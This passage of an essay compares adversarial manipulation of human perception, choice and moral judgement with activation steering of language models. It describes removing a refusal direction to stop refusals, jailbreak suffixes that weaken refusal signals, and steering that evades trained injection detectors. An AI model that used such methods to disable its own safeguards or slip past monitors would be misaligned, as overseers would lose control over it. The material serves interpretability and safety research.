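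If the brain's neurons are about as sensitive as the units of an adversarially trained classifier, such a classifier may also be a better surrogate for human perception. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this on 119 people, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. Like Elsayed and Veerabadran, they fitted nothing to human responses, but they used a surrogate with adversarial training.

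Changes of size 30 from an ordinary classifier hardly increased people's mistakes. With changes of the same size from an adversarially trained classifier, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Both figures include a correction for inattentive answers. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on the size of the change, had no effect. In follow-up tests, people made errors about as often whether they saw a picture for 100 milliseconds or 800.

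The better surrogate explains more of this than the size of the changes does, as Elsayed's changes were larger:

| Size of change | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 | People can't detect it, but a monkey's neurons respond to it |
| 1.7 | One pixel turned from black to white |
| About 3 | The most that the smallest changes used by Veerabadran and colleagues could amount to |
| About 4 | On average, makes a monkey's recording site respond to a disfavoured picture as if it were a favourite |
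| 30 | The main test by Gaziv and colleagues in 2023, and roughly the point up to which random changes leave human recognition intact |
| 49 | The changes used by Elsayed and colleagues |
| 130 | The typical difference between two unrelated photographs |
| 388 | The largest change possible |

The animal experiment is also harder to dismiss with Dujmović and colleagues' objections, because all nine options were animals and people named the target animal more than five times as often as chance would predict. It would still be worth asking people to describe the pictures in their own words.

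A more serious problem is that people may not have been making a mistake at all. Guo and colleagues, whose paper came from the same laboratory, had cited earlier work to warn that above a size of about 20, anyone can fool people by pasting a small object into a picture, without a surrogate. The main results of the 2023 experiment came from changes of size 30. If the optimiser in effect drew a bird into a photograph of a dog, people who answer "bird" are responding reasonably to misleading evidence, and their answers don't reveal a flaw in human vision. The failure of simple blending shows that the optimiser did more than overlay a second picture, but it doesn't settle whether the result is still a picture of a dog.

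A picture with bird-like features gives people some reason to say "bird", whereas an unreadable suffix gives a language model no reason to comply. The changes generated with ordinary classifiers are more like the suffix, because they mean nothing to human eyes, and they had almost no effect on people. On this evidence, people resist meaningless changes to a picture far better than ordinary networks do. It is unknown whether people also resist the worst of these changes, because nobody has a good enough surrogate to find them.

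Even the adversarially trained classifier was an imperfect guide. Changes had to be about twice as large to produce the same error rate in people as in a similar classifier. Gaziv and colleagues treat their success rates as lower bounds, for the same reason as in the monkey experiment. They don't know whether every picture has a close variant that people misclassify, or how much people differ in which changes mislead them.

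### Pushing several neurons at once

Controlling a group of neurons is harder than getting one to fire strongly. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to move the activity of about ten recording sites in a direction chosen beforehand, using only small changes to what a monkey was looking at. With two sites, for example, the aim might be to raise the activity of site A and keep site B unchanged. If A then rises by 3 units and B by 1, the intended effect is 3 and the side effect is 1.

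On the first day of each experiment, a monkey saw more than 10,000 photographs, twice each. Overnight, the researchers fitted a surrogate model to the monkey's responses and used it to alter a new set of photographs, which they tested the next day. They ran six such experiments with three monkeys.

In the main tests, activity moved in the chosen direction by 2.7σ on average, where about 4σ covers almost the whole range of a site's normal responses. The intended effect was about 2.6 times as large as the side effects, and 4.9 times as large when averaged over several photographs, because the direction of the side effects varied between photographs and they partly cancelled out. In one of the simpler tests, which aimed to raise the activity of a single site, that site fired 514 times a second on average, although the original photographs had never raised it above 294. The other sites changed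 little. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers.

A separate test used sequences of pictures that imitated a glance moving around a scene. The researchers chose 11 target patterns for a group of six sites so that the patterns, placed side by side, spelled "MIT". The letters were recognisable in the recordings.

Judging by the surrogate's predictions, no fixed change would work on every photograph, so there seems to be no equivalent here of a universal suffix. An attacker outside the laboratory would have to know what someone was about to look at and compute a new change for each view. Gaziv and colleagues imagine augmented-reality glasses computing these changes fast enough, for beneficial purposes, but they haven't built such a system.

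The surrogate also predicted better results than the researchers got in the monkeys' brains. To find out why, they replaced the monkey with artificial units taken from the surrogate's own underlying network, and fitted a new surrogate to those units' responses. Even with a huge set of pictures, the ratio of intended effects to side effects was five times lower than predicted. This is a useful measure of what an attacker loses by not having the weights. Although the target was very similar to the surrogate, the attack lost most of its precision because the surrogate had to be fitted using only inputs and outputs.

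The inferior temporal cortex has roughly 10 million neurons, and each experiment controlled about ten sites. The researchers measured no effect on what the monkeys saw or did. They suggest that many different patterns of activity may correspond to the same percept. If so, someone could change these neurons' activity a great deal without the animal noticing, and controlling a few neurons would not mean controlling its behaviour. They also speculate that the same method could reach areas connected to the visual cortex, such as the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, but this remains untested.

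### Rewards on a schedule

An attacker can also fit a surrogate to behaviour, without electrodes. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan did this for simple choices in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). In their first task, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and saw a smiley face if they had won a reward or a sad face if they hadn't. Before each choice, a program set which squares, if any, would give a reward. It was designed to make people prefer one square, the target.

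The program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't reward the target every time. But people saw only the result for the square they chose, so they missed any reward on the other one. The program could therefore assign the target's rewards to turns when people were likely to choose it, and the other square's rewards to turns when people were unlikely to choose that square.

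Suppose, for example, that a person is 90 per cent likely to choose the target in 50 of 100 rounds, and equally likely to choose either square in the other 50. The program places all 25 rewards for each square in the rounds where the person favours the target. On average, the person will choose the target 45 + 25 = 70 times and collect 22.5 of its rewards. They will choose the other square 30 times and collect 2.5.

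| | Rewards assigned | Times chosen | Rewards seen | Apparent rate of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target square | 25 | 70 | 22.5 | 32% |
| Other square | 25 | 30 | 2.5 | 8% |

The equal budgets therefore appear to this person to differ fourfold. The program needs to predict when each choice is likely, so it learns from a surrogate, a small neural network that the researchers fitted to the choices of 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. They trained the program by having it play repeatedly against this network, because practising on real people would have taken far too long. The program could retry without limit on the surrogate, and the people it later faced needed to play only once.

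The finished program then played against 157 new people, who chose the target 70 per cent of the time. The surrogate had chosen it 76.4 per cent of the time, so most of the effect carried over. During play, the surrogate predicted each person's next move from their earlier choices and rewards, and the program used these predictions to adjust its plan. Because it adapts to each person, the program is more like a skilled manipulator than a fixed picture or suffix is.

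Dezfouli and colleagues report that the same framework also steered behaviour in a task that tests whether people can hold back a response and in a game in which players decide how far to trust each other. In the trust game, one version of the program was designed to maximise its own earnings and another to bring about a fair outcome, so the method isn't tied to harmful goals. The surrogates were tiny. The network for human choices between the squares had ten internal cells and the one for the trust game had three, according to the paper's supplement. A surrogate has little to learn in a simple game with few possible moves, and it would be rash to expect networks of that size to capture how someone decides whether to betray a friend.

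A move from 50 to 70 per cent is much larger than the effects of subtle changes to pictures, but it doesn't require any flaw in human reasoning. In the invented example, the program rigged the evidence so that the target really did pay more often when the person chose it, and preferring it was a sensible response to what they had seen. People are vulnerable to this because they learn from experience, and a learner that ignored its experience would do worse in most other situations.

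### The distance to a moral value

Researchers have computed pictures that lead most viewers to name a chosen animal, and a program has steered individual players towards a chosen square. Neither needed anything more invasive than a screen. The argument from unequal access was that nobody can compute which change would produce a chosen behaviour in a given person, or undo a failed attempt. The first part is therefore too strong for percepts and simple choices.

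The claim holds up better for values, partly because of the data a surrogate needs. Guo and colleagues used about 100,000 responses to fit a surrogate for 21 recording sites. Gaziv and colleagues typically showed each test picture about 40 times in random order and averaged the results. This works because a visual neuron responds in roughly the same way every time, so the researcher has something close to a reset. Someone who hears the same argument against their convictions 40 times will remember the earlier times and may well get annoyed. Researchers could pool answers from many people instead, as Dezfouli and colleagues did, but then the surrogate describes an average person and may miss what would sway a particular individual.

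The effects are also a long way from a change of values. Calling a dog a bird doesn't change what anyone cares about, and a preference for the left-hand square is useful only within the game. Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues both suggest that a politician's photograph might be altered to make the person look more or less trustworthy, but neither group tried it. That would come closer to changing a judgement with moral weight, though it would still be a judgement about one face.

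None of these experiments reversed a moral value or tried to, so they don't show whether some computed sequence of words and images would make an honest person dishonest. The lack of a known example isn't strong evidence that human values are stable, because nobody has searched for such a sequence using a surrogate that predicts a person's values as well as the monkey's surrogate predicted the activity of its neurons.

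## Steering a model by changing its internal activity

Gaziv and colleagues could change a monkey's neural activity only in ways that a picture can produce. Someone with a model's weights can change its activations directly, at any layer. It is hard to know what to change, though, because a concept usually involves many activations.

### Finding a direction

Researchers usually begin with two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as formal and informal letters. They run the model on both sets, record the activations at the same layer and average them over each set. The difference between the averages is the direction:

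direction = average activation on formal texts − average activation on informal texts.

Suppose again that we have only two numbers instead of thousands, and that the averages are (3, 1) for formal texts and (1, 1) for informal ones. The difference is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length gives the unit direction *r* = (1, 0). In this model, the first number tracks formality and the second tracks something else, such as whether the text is about cooking.

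To remove formality from an activation *x*, the researcher projects the direction out:

new activation = *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*,

where *x* · *r* measures how far *x* extends along *r*. If *x* is (2.5, 4), then *x* · *r* is 2.5, and the result is (0, 4). To make the model's text more formal, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction:

new activation = *x* + α*r*.

With α = 3, the same activation becomes (5.5, 4). The second number stays at 4 in both cases, so the text should still be about cooking.

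Removal sets the first number to 0 for every text. This doesn't make a text informal, but later layers can no longer use this direction to distinguish formal from informal text. Adding three units takes the activation to 5.5, beyond the formal average of 3, and later layers may have had little training on values that high. The example is also unusually clean. If the formal letters had all been about law and the informal ones about food, the direction would have mixed formality with topic.

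### Traits, characters and refusals

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) apply this method to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure is automatic and needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. Developers can add the vector to strengthen the trait, subtract it to suppress the trait, or monitor how far the activations extend along it. Later researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of the five personality dimensions psychologists commonly use, and found that they could combine the vectors.

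Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents the model's usual character as a whole. They told three open-weight models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had them answer 240 questions under five instructions per role. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies that stayed in character, then found the direction along which these averages varied most. In all three models, roles such as reviewer and consultant were at one end of this direction, and roles such as bard and ghost were at or near the other. The models' default character was near the consultant end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default character minus the average over the roles.

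Steering a model away from the Assistant end made it more likely to stop identifying as an AI. When told to play an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally described itself as a language model, but with some steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. When steered much further, two of the models began to write mystical, theatrical prose.

Steering can also protect a model. Lu and colleagues set a minimum value for activations along the axis and raised them to it only when they fell below. In the formality example, with a minimum of 2, the activation (2.5, 4) would stay the same and (0.5, 4) would become (2, 4). On two of the models, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on jailbreaks that assign the model a villainous role, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. The researchers used these same tests to choose the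 best of many settings, so the result may somewhat overstate the benefit.

A model's activations can also drift along the axis during a conversation, without anyone altering them directly. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The activations stayed near the Assistant end when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Replies far from the Assistant end were followed by harmful ones more often, though the correlation was moderate. The drift is evidence against the stability of the model's character, regardless of what an attacker with white-box access could do.

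The best-known result concerns refusals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models, which are now old. For each model they found one direction whose removal made refusals of harmful requests much rarer, with little effect on other abilities. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

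### The cost of pushing harder

Steering has little effect when it is weak and damages the text when it is strong. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), researchers gave a model a harmless task and steered it towards seven styles of question. As they increased the strength, the questions matched the intended style better but scored lower for fluency and format.

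Steering can make a model's answers much less coherent and more likely to stray off topic. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with asking for the same behaviour in the prompt. Steering worked at least as well as prompting for personality traits and undesirable dispositions, but much worse for imitating public figures, which requires knowledge. Steering's average score for coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. Its average score for staying on topic was 44.0, while two kinds of prompt scored 78.6 and 82.4. These are averages over all the trials, so a carefully chosen steering strength might do better.

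Ordinary ability tests may not detect when steering makes a model incoherent. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that a small Qwen model became incoherent before its instruction-following score fell. It became incoherent sooner when steered towards an extreme character than towards a neutral one. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), by contrast, reports severe losses on a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, but it tested only one steering strength.

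Gentler steering methods do less harm. Lu and colleagues' minimum has no effect while the activations are in their normal range, which probably explains why it did so little harm. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered a recent Qwen model towards honesty and compassion. Applying the same change everywhere made the text less coherent as the strength increased, whereas two methods that controlled the steering more closely disturbed the activations less.

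Such damage limits what steering can show about values. If a steered model answers a harmful request with gibberish, it has neither refused nor come to favour a different outcome.

### Do models notice?

A surgeon who stimulates a patient's brain can ask whether the patient feels anything unusual. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models a similar question. He told each model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one. He computed a direction for each of 50 words and added it to the activations while the model answered. A reply counted as a success only if it named the concept and reported the injection before mentioning the word. Without the requirement on order, a model that had started writing about amphitheatres, for example, could have inferred the answer from its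 own text.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 per cent. With stronger injections, the concept dominated the model's response and the model no longer answered the question properly.

False alarms matter because a model that always answers yes would detect every injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ran this test on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, with 500 concepts. Before its training as a chat assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. The finished chat model detected only 10.8 per cent of injections but had no false alarms. Removing the chat model's refusal direction raised detection to 63.8 per cent and false alarms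 to 7.3 per cent. The paper suggests that safety training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, which hides some of what they can detect.

Encouragement in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model's activations for an earlier part of a conversation. The model, which has 32 billion weights, almost always denied the injection, although its inner layers contained clear signs of it. It reported the injection far more often when the prompt included a document arguing that AI systems can introspect.

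Developers can also train for detection directly. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models on examples with and without injections, then tested them on new concepts. They reasoned that an injection should be easier to detect the more it stands out from normal variation. In the simplest case,

detectability = α / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of ordinary activations along the direction. Adding three units stands out if σ is 1 but hardly at all if σ is 10. Detection did rise steeply with strength, and the best model reached 95.5 per cent. But the models had learned to recognise a particular kind of direction. They mostly missed directions that researchers had computed in very different ways, so an attacker might evade them by changing methods.

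| Model | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, with the concept named | 0 in 100 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B before chat training | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with its refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.3% | Not given |
| Qwen 32B with the document on introspection | 39.9% | 0.6 points higher than without it |
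| Qwen 2.5 32B after training to detect steering | 95.5% | 0% |

An injection might also make a model say yes to everything. Lindsey checked this by asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Smaller models do worse on such checks. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift towards yes explained the whole effect in the small models it tested. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found the same shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but also found that this model could partly tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection.

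Researchers disagree about what it shows when a model detects an injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect an injection without having access to its content. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that detection can be accurate, but questions whether the model represents its own state or merely reacts to an irregularity. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) would count detection as introspection as long as the model's report depends on the internal change and doesn't simply put that change into words. The distinction matters less for defence against an attacker, because detection is useful even if the model doesn't understand what it has detected.

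A bigger limitation is that most of these prompts told the model what to look for, which an attacker wouldn't do. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

### Do models resist?

Detecting an injection doesn't seem to help a model withstand it. Rivera and Africa steered five of their models towards chosen wrong answers to factual questions, before and after training them to detect injections. All five gave the chosen answers more often after the training. For the Qwen model that was best at detection, the rate rose from 21.2 to 34.8 per cent.

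The untrained models seemed more resistant partly because steering made their replies incoherent. At the highest steering strength, 55 per cent of the untrained Qwen model's replies were incoherent, so they didn't contain the chosen wrong answer. The trained model stayed fluent and often gave that answer. The fine-tuning had also weakened the model's refusals before any steering, so these results don't show that detection itself makes a model easier to steer.

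Some models recover from steering partway through a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models to explain everyday matters, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated concept. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation, although the steering was still active.

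This was rare. Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4 per cent of its steered replies, and the new attempt was better about half the time, so it recovered in 3.8 per cent of steered replies. The four smaller models recovered in less than 1 per cent. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8 per cent.

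A steered model could recover because it detects the steering or because it reads its own strange text. To test which, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent with steering, and about 95 per cent of its corrections succeeded. Reading the text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering makes the mistake harder both to notice and to correct.

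What happens after a restart is less clear. The researchers compared three ways of continuing a reply under steering, in 447 cases:

| What came before the steered text | Average score for relevance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

Having on-topic text to continue from accounts for (30.4 − 8.7) / (54.5 − 8.7), or about 47 per cent, of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues think that internal mechanisms may contribute to the rest, but that a model's own correction may also help it more than a generic passage does. There could also be a selection effect, because they define these cases as ones where the reply improved but did not select the other continuations for success.

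McKenzie and colleagues used only harmless topics and unrelated concepts in their experiment. A model steered from closets to cookery produces text that is obviously out of place, whereas a model steered to comply with a harmful request would still be answering the question. The experiment does not settle what happens in that second case, which matters most for the stability of values.

### What a single direction shows

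If removing one direction stops a model from refusing, its aversion to causing harm might seem to be a very simple thing. But a complicated process can end in a simple step. Suppose a model refuses whenever

*w* · *x* > *c*,

where *x* is the activation in a late layer, *w* is a fixed direction and *c* is a threshold. Removing *w* sets the left-hand side to 0, so if *c* is positive the model never refuses. This would be true whether earlier layers had produced *x* by matching a few forbidden words or by carefully working out who might get hurt. The direction shows how the model reads out its decision and leaves open how it reached it.

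There also seem to be many such directions. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are harmful, that are too vague or that treat the model as a human being. The cosine similarity between these directions, which would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they were at right angles, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for more information.

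Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. Turning it up eventually makes the model refuse requests about yoga as well as bomb-making. Someone who cares about preventing harm distinguishes between the two, so this would be a strange way to store a value. The detection experiments also suggest that the refusal direction isn't a stored value, since removing it from Gemma made the model more likely to report an injected thought.

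Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found one direction that separates harmful from harmless requests and another that separates refused from accepted ones. Adding either could make a model refuse a harmless request. To distinguish the two directions' effects, they asked the model whether harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

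This suggests that the refusal direction affects the reply more than the model's assessment of the request. When a steered model warns that yoga is dangerous, it may be producing a reason to fit a refusal that the steering has already caused. Zhao and colleagues also found that optimised jailbreak suffixes generally weakened the refusal signal, but in some cases the activations still marked the request as harmful. Suffixes therefore seem to sometimes switch off refusals without changing the assessment. With persuasive rewording, the activations sometimes marked the request as harmless, which suggests that persuasion can change the assessment as well.

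A model that marks a request as harmful and then helps anyway is not showing a disposition to prevent harm. Recognising harm takes only knowledge, which a con artist also has, so these cases don't show that the model's values survive. The value may still be there but blocked, or it may have consisted only of the refusal.

Switching off the steering can't settle this, because the old behaviour will return in either case. A better test would give the steered model choices that don't include refusing, such as two workable plans, one of which endangers bystanders. If it still reliably picked the safer plan, that would be evidence of a value that the refusal direction doesn't control. Zhao and colleagues' question about harm is similar, but it tests what a model can recognise rather than what it favours.

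## Changing human motivation by stimulation and drugs

Doctors can also change brain activity directly with electrodes, magnetic fields or drugs. Some of these methods affect what people want or how they judge other people's actions, so they are the closest human counterpart to activation steering.

### Urges from an electrode

Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain operations and pass a small current through parts of the cortex to find out what those parts do. *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues, 2009) describes doing this with seven patients. Stimulating the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong intention and desire to move. According to Discover, a 76-year-old man said he hadn't moved but had wanted to roll his tongue in his mouth. After a stronger pulse, a 42-year-old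 man exclaimed that his hand had moved, although the researchers detected no movement.

*Consciousness, decision making, and volition* describes a similar progression in the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements. A weak current there gave people an urge to move a particular body part, and a stronger current at the same point made the muscles contract. The urge therefore seems to be part of the normal preparation for that movement.

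Wanting to roll your tongue is a desire but not a value, because a value has to last longer than a brief stimulation. In *The Will to Persevere Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues (2013) produced something closer to a character trait. They stimulated the anterior midcingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, in two patients with epilepsy. Both patients expected an imminent challenge and felt determined to overcome it. Their hearts also beat faster, and they had sensations in the chest and neck. HealthDay's *Could Electrical Brain Stimulation Boost Perseverance?* reports that they felt none of this when the current was applied only 5 millimetres away, or when researchers told them it was on but delivered none. The trials without current show that the patients weren't just reporting what they thought the researchers expected. Lindsey's trials without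 an injected concept serve the same purpose.

Two patients are too few to show how common the effect is. One outside researcher, whose own theory of the region fitted the results well, told National Geographic that people should treat the findings with caution. *Function of the Human Cingulate Cortex* (2026) stimulated many parts of the cingulate cortex in epilepsy patients, and the most common responses were bodily sensations such as numbness, tingling shocks and itching. This cortex looks like one continuous piece of tissue but consists of separate zones, which may have different functions (Apps, 2018, *Stimulating cingulate*). That would explain why moving the current by 5 millimetres made such a difference.

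It also means that researchers have to find an effective site largely by trying different places and asking the patient. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* (2026) collected reports from 660 sites in 63 people, about ten sites per person. A researcher who has a model's weights can compute a direction instead.

### Why a location is harder to steer with

An electrode acts on a place, whereas steering acts on a pattern. Suppose that when someone feels determined, neuron A becomes more active and its neighbour B becomes less active by the same amount. The direction for determination is then (1, −1). If A and B were units in a language model, a researcher could add exactly this pattern. An electrode beside them might raise the activity of both equally, which adds (1, 1). The change along the direction for determination is proportional to

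(1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 0,

so the current does nothing for determination, however strong it is. If both neurons normally became more active with determination, the direction would be (1, 1) and the same electrode would work well.

Real currents have more complicated effects and also influence distant regions through the brain's connections. But the example suggests why stimulation can so readily produce an urge to move the hand. The brain's movement areas group many cells by body part, so neighbouring cells often have related functions. Nobody knows whether the cells involved in something like honesty are grouped similarly. If they are scattered among cells with other functions, no single electrode could stimulate them alone.

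### Movement at the price of mania

Unlike the brief effects described so far, deep brain stimulation can continue for years. Surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a stimulator in the chest. *Losing Meaning* says the stimulator can be adjusted or turned off with a remote control. Doctors use deep brain stimulation mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, which causes tremor, stiffness and slowness.

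*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004), a Dutch case report, describes a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose doctors had implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small brain structure that helps control movement. Three years later he was in hospital with mania caused by the stimulation. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make decisions. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and his insight returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became much worse. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) recount that the stimulation could be adjusted less as his disease progressed.

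This resembles the trade-off in steering between a strong effect and coherent text. In both cases, it may be impossible to get the wanted effect without the unwanted one by adjusting the strength. The doctors, however, couldn't reset the patient and had to look for a better setting while he got sicker.

The case is strong evidence that the current caused the mania, because the patient's judgement returned when the doctors changed the settings. One case doesn't show how often this happens. It also shows little about whether stimulation can produce a chosen value, since the doctors were treating his movement problems and caused the mania by accident.

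### The dispute over personality change

Ethicists have often discussed how deep brain stimulation may change a patient's personality. Gilbert and colleagues have replied that the evidence is thinner than this discussion suggests. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* illustrates how limited the evidence is. Forty patients filled in personality questionnaires before surgery and after three months of stimulation. Afterwards they described themselves as less persistent, and their relatives said they acted with less forethought.

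During those three months, the patients' movement had improved and their doctors had reduced their dopamine medication. Either change could have affected the answers. The questionnaires also have about 17 scales between them, counting the relatives' answers separately. If the researchers tested every scale at the usual 5 per cent threshold, they could expect about one significant result by chance. They reported three, with the smallest *p*-value at 0.006, so the results are suggestive but not firm.

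*Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, a reply by clinicians to Gilbert and colleagues, emphasises that Parkinson's disease and the side effects of its treatment can alter mood, personality and thinking, which makes it harder to attribute any particular change to the electrodes. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025) covers 17 people with deep brain stimulation and 15 with a pump that delivers medication. Patients and relatives reported that conscientiousness had fallen and neuroticism had risen, although the amounts differed between treatments. Electrodes can't explain the changes in people who only had a pump.

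*Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarises a 2020 study by Thomson, who interviewed 11 patients and their caregivers before surgery and nine months after it. The interviews suggest that stimulation restored the personality some patients had before they became ill, and that personality changes were most pronounced when they accompanied progression of the disease. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives described more impulsive, irritable or selfish behaviour after treatment began. Some of these changes disappeared within months, but others remained.

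In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) name the lack of randomised trials as a general limitation of this research. Gilbert's objection therefore still applies to lasting personality changes. It is weaker for acute states such as the Dutch patient's mania, because doctors could change the current and watch the mental state change with it.

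### Magnets and failed attempts at harm

Transcranial magnetic stimulation needs no surgery. A coil held against the head produces a magnetic field that induces weak currents in the brain underneath, and these temporarily stop nearby cells from firing normally. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) applied the stimulation to a region above and behind the right ear that is active when people think about others' intentions.

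Young and colleagues found that people judged failed attempts at harm more leniently when the researchers stimulated this region than when they stimulated a control site. In one story, a man lets his girlfriend cross a bridge he knows is unsafe, but she gets across unharmed. Participants rated each action from 1, absolutely forbidden, to 7, absolutely permissible. The effect appeared both with 25 minutes of stimulation before the judgement and with half-second bursts during it. The two experiments had only eight and 12 participants. Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, told MIT News that the stimulation biases moral judgements without completely reversing them.

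Even this bias need not be a change in values. The stimulation may instead have changed the information that went into the judgement, by making it harder to take account of what the man intended. A person who cared just as much about preventing harm would then judge him more leniently, because the girlfriend came to no harm.

Later experiments mostly used transcranial direct current stimulation, which sends a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. Depending on its direction, the current is supposed to make the brain tissue below more or less excitable. *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* (Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues, 2016) compares Young's results with those of two 2015 studies, by Sellaro and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues, and reports two new experiments.

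| Experiment | Participants | Intended effect on the region | Attempted harm | Accidental harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, both experiments | 8 and 12 | Disrupt | More lenient | No change |
| Ye | 36 in all | Less excitable | More lenient | No change |
| Sellaro | 60 in all | Less excitable | No change | No change |
| Sellaro | Same study | More excitable | No change | More lenient |
| Leloup, weaker current | 48 | Less excitable | No change | Slightly harsher, marginally significant |
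| Leloup, stronger current | 75 | Less excitable | No change | More lenient |

Only Ye's study found the same pattern as Young's, and it stimulated the left side of the brain at the same time. Leloup and colleagues asked how much blame or punishment someone deserved instead of what was permissible, so their experiments weren't exact replications. But the direction of their effect reversed between the weaker and the stronger current, which is a poor sign for anyone hoping to steer a judgement by this method. (They also asked about blame in one experiment and punishment in the other, which may have contributed.)

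Soutschek and Mattes, in *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior* (2025), combined 94 papers on stimulating this region on either side of the brain. They measured effects as

standardised difference = (average with stimulation − average without it) / standard deviation.

For moral judgements, the effect size was 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.57), based on 381 people. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size moves the average person from the 50th percentile of unstimulated people to about the 64th. Magnetic stimulation affected norm-governed social behaviour, which includes moral judgements, more than weak currents through the scalp did.

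The combined figure is good evidence that stimulating this region affects moral judgement, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict how. Soutschek and Mattes took the main outcome of each study, so a study that affected judgements of accidents and one that affected judgements of failed attempts can both add to the average.

### Drugs that act across the brain

A drug reaches far more of the brain than an electrode or a coil. Dopamine agonists imitate dopamine, a chemical signal that patients with Parkinson's disease lack in the areas that control movement. But the drugs also act on other areas, including those involved in reward. Some patients who take them develop impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour.

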